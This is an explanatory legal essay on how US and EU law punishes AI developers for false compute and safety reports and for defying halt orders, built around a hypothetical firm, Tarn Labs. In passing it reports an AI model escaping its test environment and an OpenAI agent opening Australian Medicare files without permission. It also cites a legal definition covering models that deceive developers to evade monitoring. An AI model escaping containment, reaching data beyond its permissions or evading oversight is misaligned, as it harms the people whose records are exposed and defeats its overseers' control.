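# Liability of AI developers and suppliers for false reports and for defying halt orders

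## The duties to report truthfully and to stop, and the kinds of liability behind them

Companies that build the most capable AI models are increasingly required to tell regulators and the public the truth about their models and about dangerous incidents. Several American bills would also require them to suspend a model when the government orders it. Related rules apply to suppliers, the firms that sell or rent the chips, servers and cloud computing on which the models run. A false report is a legally required or regulated statement to a regulator or the public that is untrue or misleading on a point that matters. A halt order is a binding government order to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model.

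Suppose a company called Tarn Labs has a billion dollars in yearly revenue and sells a chatbot in Europe and the United States. It trains a new model with about 1.3 × 10^26 arithmetic operations but tells regulators that it used 8 × 10^24, which covers only the last stage of training. A year later, the US government concludes that the model could carry out a devastating cyberattack and orders Tarn to suspend it. Tarn cuts off its customers but leaves one copy running for its own engineers.

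Understating the figure breaches a duty to report. *Recital 112* of the European Union's AI Act, in Mishcon de Reya's edition, explains that a company whose model crosses the Act's threshold should notify the AI Office, the EU's supervisor for such models, within two weeks of the model crossing it or of learning that it will. Tarn never notifies the office. In California, the false figure hides that Tarn is a frontier developer, a company that has trained or begun to train a model above a computing threshold set by law. Tarn therefore skips the safety documents that the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires such companies to publish. The statute does not list a compute total among the things to publish, so Tarn's clearest breach there is failing to publish the documents rather than understating the figure.

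Leaving the copy running would break the duty to stop. One bill before the U.S. Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's internal use as well as its sale, so cutting off customers' access would be no defence. Halt orders also depend in part on truthful reports, because the Secretary needs facts to justify an order and many of them come from the developer. A company that lies convincingly may never receive an order.

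### Why governments rely on what developers tell them

A pollution inspector can take samples from a river, but nobody outside Tarn can test a model that only Tarn's staff use. The training logs, test results and model weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs) are on machines that the company owns or rents, and the company decides who sees them.

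At first, governments accepted whatever companies chose to publish. The California Legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently, so it made reporting mandatory. For incident reports, it gave the further reason that officials can't respond to a danger they haven't heard about.

Outside auditors would reduce this dependence but not end it, because they would still start from the developer's own files. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organization, a private auditor licensed by the government, and give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. Nat Purser told AP, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful. Her research institute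 favours mandatory audits, but AP also describes AI systems that now do more of the development work while their reasoning becomes less transparent. Those changes would make even an honest company's account of its own model less complete.

### Training compute and the thresholds

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. For the usual kind of language model there is a rule of thumb:

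C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. If Tarn's model has 500 billion parameters and trains on 40 trillion tokens, C is 1.2 × 10^26. C can also be calculated from the hardware. If Tarn rents 30,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and gets 40 percent of that speed in practice, a run of ten million seconds, or about 116 days, gives the same figure.

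That covers only the main training run, which engineers call pre-training. Tarn then spends another 8 × 10^24 operations on fine-tuning, the later training that shapes how the model behaves. Tarn reported only this figure. Both Senate Bill 53 and the FRONTIER Act add fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run, which brings Tarn to about 1.3 × 10^26. The EU count is broader and, according to the European Commission's text of *Recital 111*, includes work done to improve a model before deployment, such as generating synthetic training data. If Tarn used 2 × 10^25 operations to write practice problems for its model, its EU total is about 1.5 × 10^26. Both totals are correct under their own rules, so a difference between two filings doesn't by itself prove that Tarn lied.

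The compute thresholds differ by a factor of ten. Under *Article 51* of the EU Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which places it in the class of models with systemic risk. California's law, the FRONTIER Act and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* all define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, regardless of its capabilities.

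Regulators use the amount of compute used in training as a threshold mostly because it is known early. Recital 111 acknowledges that people understand a model's full abilities better once it is on the market, and it treats compute as one relevant approximation of those abilities. A developer has to reserve chips months ahead, so it can foresee that it will cross a compute threshold before there is a model to test.

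The approximation is crude, and it becomes less accurate over time because better algorithms get more ability out of the same number of operations. The California Legislature noted that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future. The European Commission can amend its threshold as the technology changes, but the official in charge under the FRONTIER Act could only raise the American one. That looks like a mistake if the worry is that dangerous models will become cheaper to train.

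A second bill in the U.S. Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), uses the cost of training instead of a count of operations. It would cover systems whose training compute would cost more than $100 million at the market price of cloud computing, if the company also earns at least $500 million a year from them. Coverage would therefore depend partly on chip rental prices. Tarn's main run took about 83 million chip-hours, so that run alone would put its model over the cost threshold at $2 per chip-hour but not at $1. When EU officials assess a model individually, the criteria in Annex XIII, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, also let them use estimated cost, training time or energy use instead of a direct count.

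A threshold, whatever its unit, gives companies an unusually strong reason to lie about the number it measures, because a company that falls below it escapes every other duty that depends on it. California's legislators seem to have seen the problem. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year and must aim for ones that parties other than the developer can verify.

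### Four legal consequences

American law could respond to Tarn in four ways, which differ in who brings the case and how much they must prove.

A civil penalty is a sum paid to the state for breaking a rule, without a criminal conviction. Only California's Attorney General can sue for one under the state's Senate Bill 53. The FRONTIER Act would let the US Attorney General sue and, for the reporting duties, also state attorneys general who have opted in to receive the reports. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would impose the penalty directly, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Civil cases usually require proof by a preponderance of the evidence, which means that the claim is more likely true than not. Senate Bill 53 mentions that standard only for employees who sue over retaliation, but there is little reason to expect a different one in a penalty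 suit.

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, and anyone who disobeys it risks punishment for contempt of court. For Tarn's second act, an injunction matters more than a penalty, since a rich company can pay the penalty and leave the model on. The government's lawyers would bring the case and would again have to prove it by a preponderance of the evidence. Normally they would also have to show that irreparable harm will follow without the injunction and that other remedies would be inadequate. The FRONTIER Act would drop both requirements for injunctions that enforce halt orders. Once the Attorney General shows that someone has violated a halt order or is about to, the court would have to require compliance.

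People who have suffered a loss sue for damages themselves. They too must prove their case by a preponderance of the evidence, but they must also show an injury and connect it to what the defendant did. New York's RAISE Act creates no private right to sue over its violation, and only the Attorney General can seek penalties under the California law. Both statutes leave other law unchanged, so a hospital that lost its records to Tarn's model could still sue for negligence. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists two congressional bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let plaintiffs hold developers and operators liable for hacking incidents. The proposed FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would shield licensed auditors from nearly all suits over catastrophic harm. The exception is wilful misconduct that causes death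 or serious physical injury, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a standard between the ordinary civil one and the criminal one.

The last kind of liability is criminal conviction. Public prosecutors bring the charge and must prove it beyond reasonable doubt, and individuals can go to prison. The FRONTIER Act would make it a crime to wilfully violate a halt order (roughly, on purpose and knowing that it is unlawful) or to wilfully direct someone else to violate one. The bill creates no crime for false reports, which would carry civil penalties instead, and the AI Kill Switch Act has no criminal penalties. Older federal criminal laws could still apply to false reporting or to defying a halt order.

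The same facts can raise several of these kinds of liability at once, with different results. If the evidence makes it 70 percent likely that Tarn's copy kept running after the order, that is enough for a civil penalty, but a criminal jury should acquit.

### Liability before anyone is hurt

Of the four, only damages require a victim, which makes them harm-based liability. The others are breach-based, meaning they can follow from the lie or the disobedience alone. Tarn would owe a penalty for a forbidden false statement even if its model never hurt anyone, and another for defying an order even if the Secretary's fears later proved exaggerated.

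The main argument for breach-based liability is that the state can sue before anyone is harmed. Senate Bill 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A suit that can begin only after such an event comes too late to protect the victims, and the company may not have enough money left to compensate them. A breach is also easier to prove, because the state has to compare a statement with the truth, or an order with what the machines were doing, and doesn't have to trace an injury back through users and other software to one model.

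One objection is that a company can pay heavily for an error that endangered nobody, and its staff may then spend their time on paperwork that does little except protect the company. California and New York both exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, and the AI Kill Switch Act would excuse trivial violations and technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days. These exceptions answer most of the objection as it applies to reports. The objection was never very strong for halt orders, because a company that has received one knows what it has to do.

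A reporting duty can still depend on harm because of how the law defines an incident. In California and New York, a developer must report the theft of model weights, or the loss of control of a model, only if death or bodily injury results. The FRONTIER Act would remove that condition. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the bill, points out that three of the bill's four kinds of reportable incident require no harm. The post, whose author disclaims legal training, reads the bill as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. That reading is plausible. An OpenAI model did break out in July 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). If nobody was injured, the two state laws would not require a company to report the escape alone as a loss of control.

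### What is law in December 2026

The EU's duty to notify is law, as is California's Senate Bill 53, which has been in force since 1 January 2026 according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Pozza, Scott and White report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The American halt-order powers described here exist only in bills, although the Commerce Department used export controls to block access to new Anthropic models temporarily in June, as Roll Call noted. Both bills were introduced in the House on 23 July and will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless it passes them. Representative Lori Trahan is already reworking the FRONTIER Act, perhaps without her Republican co-author, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues in *November 2026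 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

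## When a report counts as false

A false report has four elements: a statement, its falsity, its materiality and a recipient. Some laws require the statement to be untrue, while others require only that it be misleading. It usually has to be material, meaning capable of influencing the recipient's decision. The AI laws and bills differ on all four elements, so a statement that violates California law may not be a federal crime.

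Suppose Tarn Labs publishes a report saying that outside experts tested its new model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. That is true, but Tarn leaves out that the experts had two days, worked on an early version and asked for more time. Most readers would come away believing that the model had been seriously tested.

### The wording of the rules

| Rule | Statements it covers | What makes them wrongful | Must the error be material? |
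|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Any statement about catastrophic risk or its management; for large developers, also about following their own safety framework | False or misleading | Yes |
| RAISE Act, registration | The developer's registration statement | False | No such word |
| EU AI Act, Article 99(5) | Replies to requests from national authorities and certifying bodies | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading | No such word |
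| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Information supplied to the European Commission | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading | No such word |
| FRONTIER Act, section 4(e) | Published reports on new models | Inaccurate, or conveying a false impression | No such word |
| FRONTIER Act, section 4(k)(6) | The developer's registration statement | False | No such word |
| FRONTIER Act, section 5(p) | Very large developers' reports to the government after an audit | Misrepresentation or omission | Yes |
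| 18 U.S.C. 1001 | Statements in any federal matter | False, fictitious or fraudulent; or concealment by a trick, scheme or device | Yes |

California's rule covers the widest range of public statements. Its ban on "materially false or misleading" statements, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, isn't limited to particular documents, so a statement in a blog post or an interview could violate it. Tarn's sentence about the experts would probably count because it misleads readers about how the company manages risk.

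The exception would cover Tarn only if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. An executive who sincerely believed that two days of testing was plenty would have acted in good faith, but perhaps not reasonably. Legislators added this exception late, and a California Assembly committee's analysis lists it among the amendments that narrowed the bill, together with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million.

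The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk binds every frontier developer, but the penalty clause in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* applies only to large ones, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A developer earning $400 million could lie about the danger of its model and owe no penalty under the statute. The New York State Legislature copied both the ban and the limit on penalties when it amended the RAISE Act through bill A9449. The bill also requires large developers to register their owners, addresses and contacts, and sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to correct false information in the registration.

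The EU's list of adjectives also includes "incomplete". Article 99(5), as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, applies only when a company responds to a request from a national authority or a notified body, an organisation that certifies high-risk AI systems. Developers of general-purpose models answer mainly to the Commission. The European Commission's *Article 101* lets it fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if they intentionally or negligently supply such information.

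Article 101 mentions misleading information directly after failure to answer a request. Tarn could therefore argue that the wording on misleading information covers only answers to requests, not a false notification sent on its own initiative. This argument would help Tarn little, because the article also lets the Commission fine breaches of the Act's other provisions. Those include the duty to notify the Commission, which would mean little if a false notice satisfied it.

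### The FRONTIER Act's gaps

The bill before the U.S. Congress has three truth rules, each covering only one type of document. Section 4(e) applies to the report that a developer must publish when it releases a new or substantially changed model. It forbids knowingly making an inaccurate statement, or conveying a false impression, on any subject that the report has to cover. Those subjects include the results of risk assessments and the extent of outside testing, but not training compute. Tarn's sentence about the experts would therefore probably violate this rule too.

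Section 4(k)(6) penalises false information in registration statements, at $10,000 a day. Section 5(p) covers the reports that very large developers send to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security after an independent verification organization has assessed them. These developers have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Within 14 days of an assessment, they must also write to the auditor about how they will correct the problems found. It is unclear whether a lie in that letter counts, because section 5(p) mentions only the "post-assessment report", which is the bill's name for the later report to the government.

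The bill has no rule requiring truth in incident reports or in the summaries of risk from internal use that large developers must send every three months. Government lawyers could argue that a false incident report isn't the report the bill requires, so the developer has failed to file one. Tarn's lawyers would answer that Congress wrote such a rule for model reports and left it out for incident reports. The omission looks careless, since an incident report is the document an official is most likely to act on within hours.

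Because the bill creates no crime of false reporting, prosecutors would rely on the general federal law, *18 U.S. Code § 1001*. It sets a penalty of up to five years in prison, in ordinary cases, for knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement in a matter within the jurisdiction of any branch of the federal government. The law would cover a false incident report to the Under Secretary, but normally not a false report to California's Office of Emergency Services, because no federal body is involved.

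The FRONTIER Act would also displace much of the state law. Section 9 would stop states from enforcing laws that impose new substantive obligations on AI developers over risk disclosure and incident reporting. It would probably block California's ban on misleading statements, but it would leave in place state laws that apply to every business. If that reading is right, Tarn's chief executive could mislead an interviewer about the company's safety tests without breaking any rule written for AI developers. The bill is meant to make frontier AI more transparent, but it would then leave fewer false statements punishable than are punishable in California today.

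### When a small error matters

Suppose Tarn's report says the outside tests took place in March, but they took place in April. The statement is false but hardly material. In *United States v. Gaudin* (1995), a case under section 1001, the Supreme Court described a material statement as one that has a natural tendency to influence the decision-maker or is capable of doing so. A false statement in Tarn's report can meet this test even if the official who reads it already knows it is false.

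Several of the AI rules have no materiality requirement. Courts may be unwilling to add one, because in *United States v. Wells* (1997) the Supreme Court refused to read materiality into a bank-fraud statute that didn't mention it. On the same reasoning, a developer that knowingly overstated the number of languages its model supports would breach section 4(e) of the FRONTIER Act, which requires model reports to list them. In the EU, any gap could in principle make an answer incomplete, though the Commission must consider the gravity of the breach when it sets the fine.

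### True statements that mislead

American criminal law has long been lenient towards people who mislead with true statements. Samuel Bronston, a film producer, was testifying under oath in his company's bankruptcy when a lawyer asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that the company had once had one in Zurich. That was true, but it hid the large personal account he had kept in Switzerland for years. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a unanimous Supreme Court held that this wasn't perjury, even if Bronston meant to mislead. The Court said it was the lawyer's job to notice that the answer didn't fit the question and to ask again. *Perjury Cases*, a passage in the Justice Department's manual for prosecutors, accordingly focuses on whether the witness believed his answer was true.

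This reasoning depends on a questioner who can ask follow-up questions, and Tarn's published report has no questioner. The company decides what to write, and the reader may not know that anything is missing. *Bronston* is therefore a poor model for reporting duties, and legislators have good reason to add the word "misleading".

Courts may not extend a ban on false reports to reports that are misleading but true. Patrick Thompson borrowed $110,000 from a Chicago bank, then $20,000, then $89,000. After the bank failed, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's loan servicer sent him an invoice for about $269,000, including interest. Thompson disputed the figure and told the servicer that he had borrowed $110,000. A jury convicted him of making a false statement to influence the corporation. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the statute he was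 charged under covers false statements but not misleading ones that are true. It sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether a reasonable jury could find his words false.

An example from the argument in *Thompson* is close to Tarn's case. A doctor tells a patient that he has performed a surgery a hundred times but doesn't mention that 99 of those patients died. The government conceded that the doctor's statement could be true and still mislead. Mayer Brown's *The Supreme Court Continues Its Recent Trend of Rejecting DOJ’s Broad Reading* (2025) concludes that prosecutors now carry a heavier burden, since they must prove a statement false rather than just misleading.

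The justices relied heavily on Congress's use of the word "misleading" in other statutes, so small differences of wording in the AI rules matter. Section 4(e) of the FRONTIER Act would cover false impressions, so Tarn could not defend itself by showing that each word was true. The registration rule covers only "false information", and a judge who followed *Thompson* would probably treat the difference as deliberate. New York's registration rule has the same weakness, although New York's courts are free to interpret their own statutes differently.

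The outcome under Section 1001 is harder to predict. The section doesn't contain the word "misleading", so Tarn's lawyers would cite *Thompson*. But it prohibits "fraudulent" statements, and it separately punishes people who conceal a material fact by a trick, scheme or device. Either provision could cover a carefully worded half-truth.

Context can also turn a misleading answer into a false one. Thompson conceded that his words would have been false had someone asked him directly whether he borrowed $269,000. Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* notes that Justice Alito wrote separately to stress the same point. Regulators can apply it by asking precise questions on their forms. If a form asks how many days outside testers had with the final version of a model, the answer "two weeks" is false if the testers saw only an early version. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary prescribe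 the format of reports, and including precise questions in that format might do more good than adding another adjective to the statute.

### What a report leaves out

Some omissions break the law without making a report false. California and New York penalise a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document". If Tarn's report leaves out a required summary of its risk assessments, the state only has to compare the report with the statute and needn't prove that anyone was misled.

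Tarn has no general duty to tell the public facts that the statute doesn't list. Its silence about the early version of the model matters only because the sentence about the experts is misleading without that fact. Under the concealment part of section 1001, courts have looked for a prior legal duty to disclose. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), a federal appeals court threw out concealment convictions because the prosecutors couldn't identify one. A reporting statute can supply that duty, so the FRONTIER Act could make it a crime under section 1001 for a developer to hide facts the Act requires it to report.

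An omission from a report led to a criminal charge against the self-driving car company Cruise. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. The company then sent the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, a written report that described the collision but not the dragging.

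Federal prosecutors charged Cruise in November 2024 with providing a false record to influence a federal investigation. They brought the charge under section 1519 of the same code rather than section 1001. Section 1519 covers falsifying or concealing records and requires proof of an intent to obstruct or influence a federal matter. Cruise admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $500,000. Under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, the government would drop the charge if the company kept its promises, which included a safety compliance programme. The regulator had separately obtained a $1.5 million civil penalty in September.

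Cruise could have argued, much as Thompson did, that every line of its report was accurate. It settled, so no court ruled on that argument. The argument would have been weak, because the regulator had ordered companies to describe such crashes, and a report that omits the worst injury fails to describe the crash. AI incidents may be less clear. A developer that reports a break-in without saying that the model copied itself elsewhere has done something similar, but the comparison would be easy only if a rule specified what an incident report must contain.

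### Late reports

If a report is true but late, the breach is a failure to report on time, and the main dispute is about when the reporting period began. California gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in an archive of AI laws. New York and the FRONTIER Act allow 72 hours from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. That wording makes it harder for a company to delay reporting by continuing to investigate. All three require notice within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

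OpenAI learned in August 2026 that one of its agents, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, had opened Medicare files in Australia. It did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, but it is difficult to find a reporting duty that OpenAI broke.

Without an injury, the access wouldn't count as a loss of control in California. The state's definition of an incident also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, but opening medical or payment records doesn't meet that test by itself. If the 15-day limit had applied, a report on 10 September would have been on time only if OpenAI discovered the access on or after 26 August. New York's law uses the same definition and had not taken effect.

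The FRONTIER Act, which has no injury condition, would come closest. An agent that opens files without permission is a plausible example of a loss of control, although the bill doesn't define the phrase. Even if OpenAI learned of the access on 31 August, the 72 hours for reporting would have ended on 3 September. But the report would have gone to the US Commerce Department, and the bill contains no duty to warn a foreign government or the people whose records an agent has read.

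Australia's data breach notification scheme places the duty to notify on the organisation that holds the information, which here was the Australian government rather than OpenAI. So the delay probably broke no specific reporting duty. OpenAI still might have broken California law in one of two ways. Its published safety framework might have promised faster notice, and failing to follow its own framework would be a breach. Or it might have made a public statement during the delay that was misleading because it didn't mention the files.

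Short deadlines also make honest mistakes more likely, because a developer that reports within three days will sometimes get the cause wrong. Developers in California and New York may then file an amended report, but neither state's statute expressly requires one. That seems too weak, because an official may be relying on the first version. The FRONTIER Act goes further for audited companies. If an auditor determines that an earlier statement to the government is no longer accurate, it must report that within seven days.

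### Redactions

A visible redaction isn't a false statement, since the reader can see that something is missing. California and New York let developers redact material where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

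A developer's stated reason for redacting a report can be false. Suppose the developer Tarn reports that its model passed 37 of 40 safety tests, blacks out the three failures and gives cybersecurity as the reason. If the real reason was embarrassment, Tarn has made an untrue statement about its management of risk. Hiding the failures could also make the rest of the report misleading, for instance if those three tests were the only ones that measured dangerous abilities.

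Neither state requires developers to routinely send officials the unredacted version, so this kind of lie may go unnoticed for years. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the Under Secretary a complete copy. That seems the better rule, because someone outside the company could compare the two versions before the model had been on sale for long.

### Predictions that turn out wrong

Much of what developers report is a forecast. If Tarn writes that its model is very unlikely to enable a devastating cyberattack, and an attack follows six months later, the attack doesn't make the statement false, because events with a probability of one in a hundred do happen. If the law punished every failed forecast, companies would predict disaster in every report, and officials would learn nothing from the reports.

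Securities law has a workable approach to false opinions. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court considered opinions in documents that companies give to investors. An opinion can be untrue if the speaker doesn't hold it or if it contains a false fact. It can also mislead by leaving out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to exist. Suppose Tarn's own analysts had put the chance of an attack at 10 percent while its report called an attack very unlikely. The report could then be faulted for conflicting with their analysis, whether or not an attack ever came.

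*Omnicare* doesn't control the meaning of the AI statutes, but the good-faith exceptions lead to similar results. Good faith depends on whether Tarn believed its forecast, while reasonableness depends on the work behind it. Two days of testing on an early version is weak support for a confident claim. Developers could reduce their risk of liability, and make their reports more useful, by publishing the range of their estimates and the tests they skipped.

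### Statements to the public

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive statements without an AI-specific statute. Under section 5 of the FTC Act and the agency's 1983 policy on deception, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point that matters to their choices. An omission can be enough, and the agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. It has already used this power on claims about AI. In 2024, DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 after the agency alleged that it had never tested whether its product matched a human lawyer.

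On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An investigation isn't a finding of deception. To win a case about Tarn's report, the FTC would have to show that the claim about outside testing was likely to affect customers' decisions. That is easier to show when the customer is a hospital buying software than when it is a teenager using a free chatbot. The agency's rules on deception normally wouldn't cover a confidential lie to a regulator, since no consumer sees it. For a first deception, the FTC can usually get an order to stop but not a civil penalty. It can seek a penalty if the company breaks the order.

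A forum discussion, *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, raises the worry that rules against misleading statements will lead AI companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, because any statement might later count as misleading. The worry is reasonable for interviews and voluntary blog posts, but weaker for the reports, because large developers must publish their risk assessments.

A developer could argue that that duty to publish violates the First Amendment, because California is forcing it to express opinions on a disputed subject, the chance of an AI catastrophe. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Two 2024 decisions of the federal appeals court that covers California support this argument. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked parts of a state law that made social-media companies report how they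 define and handle hate speech and extremism. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a duty to write reports assessing how online services might harm children.

California would reply that it requires facts about a company's own product. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed the government to require purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures in advertising, if they are reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Senate Bill 53 also lets the developer largely decide what its safety framework contains, and the developer then reports the assessments it made under that framework. The social-media law concerned companies' views about other people's speech, whereas Tarn would be describing tests of its own machine.

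The reply is strong for release dates and test results but less certain for judgments about catastrophic risk, which are neither purely factual nor uncontroversial, and *NetChoice* is an awkward precedent there. Penalties for lying are safer from challenge, since even the justices who protected a man's false claim to a military medal in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) accepted that the government may punish lies told to its officials. If a court struck down only the duty to publish, Tarn could still face a penalty for its sentence about the experts, but next time it could lawfully write nothing about the tests.

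## False reports of computing power and hardware

Tarn Labs used about 1.3 × 10^26 operations to train its model but told regulators that it had used 8 × 10^24. This lie helps the company more than its statement about outside experts does, because a company that appears to be below the American threshold of 10^26 also appears to owe no safety framework, incident reports or account of its tests. Officials who believe the figure have no reason to ask for them.

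The size of the error matters less than which side of the threshold the false figure is on. If Tarn had reported 1.1 × 10^26, its duties would have been the same, and the error would hardly have been material. A company that used 1.01 × 10^26 and reported 0.99 × 10^26 would avoid all of those duties by understating its use by 2 percent. Honest estimates can easily be wrong by more than that, so lies close to the threshold are probably the hardest to prove.

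The best-known AI companies have little reason to tell this lie, because their models are plainly above the threshold and they like to tell investors how many chips they have. The temptation is greater for a company of Tarn's size, whose models are near the threshold and whose clusters attract less attention. It is also greater for a company that can dispute what counts toward the threshold, for instance because it trained its model largely on another model's output.

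American law does little to obtain the true figure for a company's compute. Neither California's required documents nor New York's registration includes it. The FRONTIER Act would create a public registry of large frontier developers, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* welcomes the registry because the Commerce Department would learn who owns these companies. But companies wouldn't have to state in their registration how much compute they have used, and a company that considers itself below the threshold wouldn't register. The bill's penalty for false information in a registration would therefore never apply to Tarn.

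Tarn's breach would instead be its failure to register and to publish, and the false figure would be evidence of why it failed. If the Under Secretary wrote to Tarn to ask for the figure and Tarn answered 8 × 10^24, section 1001 would apply, because the answer would be a false statement in a federal matter. But someone would have to suspect Tarn before asking. Congress could fix most of this by adding a line for compute to the form and requiring the form from every company that trains a model above, say, a tenth of the threshold, because a company that wanted to hide would then have to lie on the form.

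### What developers, cloud providers and chip sellers know

A developer knows what it trained, when and for how long. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rented and who paid for them, but usually not what the customer ran on them. A chip seller knows who bought the chips and where it sent them, but may learn nothing more after delivery. Lawmakers have therefore proposed that developers report their training runs, that cloud providers report their large or foreign customers, and that chip sellers report their buyers and the chips' location.

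These reports would be most useful together. Tarn rented 30,000 chips for about 116 days, enough to perform 3 × 10^26 operations at full speed. If Tarn really used only 8 × 10^24, it got less than 3 percent of the computing it paid for. Tarn could reply that it used the chips mostly to answer customers' questions, and the cloud provider's bill alone wouldn't disprove that. But Tarn's story would still have to match records it doesn't control. It might have to persuade the provider to lie too, or spread the training over several providers so that none saw a very large customer.

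### Executive Order 14110

The United States briefly required companies to report their computing power. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president powers over industry for national defence, including a broad power to demand information from companies. President Biden used the Act in Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, to have the Commerce Department collect reports from AI developers and owners of large computing clusters.

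Developers had to report if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. They had to describe their training activities, who owned and held the model weights, how they protected the weights and how the model had performed in safety tests. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second had to report each cluster's location and computing power. A cluster running at 40 percent of that speed could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

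In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed a rule to make this routine. Companies would have notified the bureau every quarter of relevant training runs or cluster purchases planned for the next six months, and answered its questions within 30 days. A company that had reported once and then had nothing more to report would have had to confirm that for seven further quarters. If it was hiding later activity, its confirmation would have been a false statement, not just a failure to report. A company that had never reported crossing the threshold would not have had to give these confirmations.

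A company that refused to answer risked much less than one that lied. Under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a person who wilfully fails to provide required information faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Someone who sent a false figure could also face prosecution under section 1001, which carries up to five years in prison. It is sensible to punish lying more heavily, since officials know when a company has refused, but $10,000 is trivial for a company that can afford a frontier training run.

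Some critics objected that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to secure military supplies, not to supervise software companies. No court settled the question. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had finished its rule, so it is hard to say whether companies would have reported honestly. The episode does show that a duty based on an executive order is of little use to a regulator who needs years of consistent figures.

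### Data centres, chips and cloud customers

A bipartisan group of U.S. senators led by Mitt Romney tried to write similar duties into statute with the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616). The bill would have created an AI safety office in the Commerce Department and required anyone who owned a data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second to report it to that office. The senators introduced the bill on 19 December 2024, and it lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

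The data-centre report would have contained only the facility's location and its owner's name, so an owner couldn't have understated computing capacity in it. To understate capacity, the owner would have had to decide privately that the building was too small to count and then file nothing. The FRONTIER Act's registry has the same weakness.

It is also unclear whether the bill would have covered the data centre that Tarn used. At 10^15 operations a second each, 30,000 chips have a maximum of 3 × 10^19, less than a third of the threshold. But AI chips work faster with less precise numbers, and if Tarn's could reach 4 × 10^15 that way, the total would be 1.2 × 10^20, which is above the threshold. The bill counted "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying the precision. "Theoretical maximum" suggests the highest figure, but an owner who reported the lower one could have argued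 with some justification that the report was not false.

For chip sellers and cloud providers, S. 5616 relied on know-your-customer rules, similar to the checks banks use to find out whose money they are handling. The new office would have set standards for collecting a customer's name, internet address, ultimate owners and intended place of use. Suppliers would have had to identify and report customers or transactions that might threaten national security, and to report to the office on how they followed the standards. A supplier that falsely claimed to check its customers would have made a false report about itself, even if every customer was honest.

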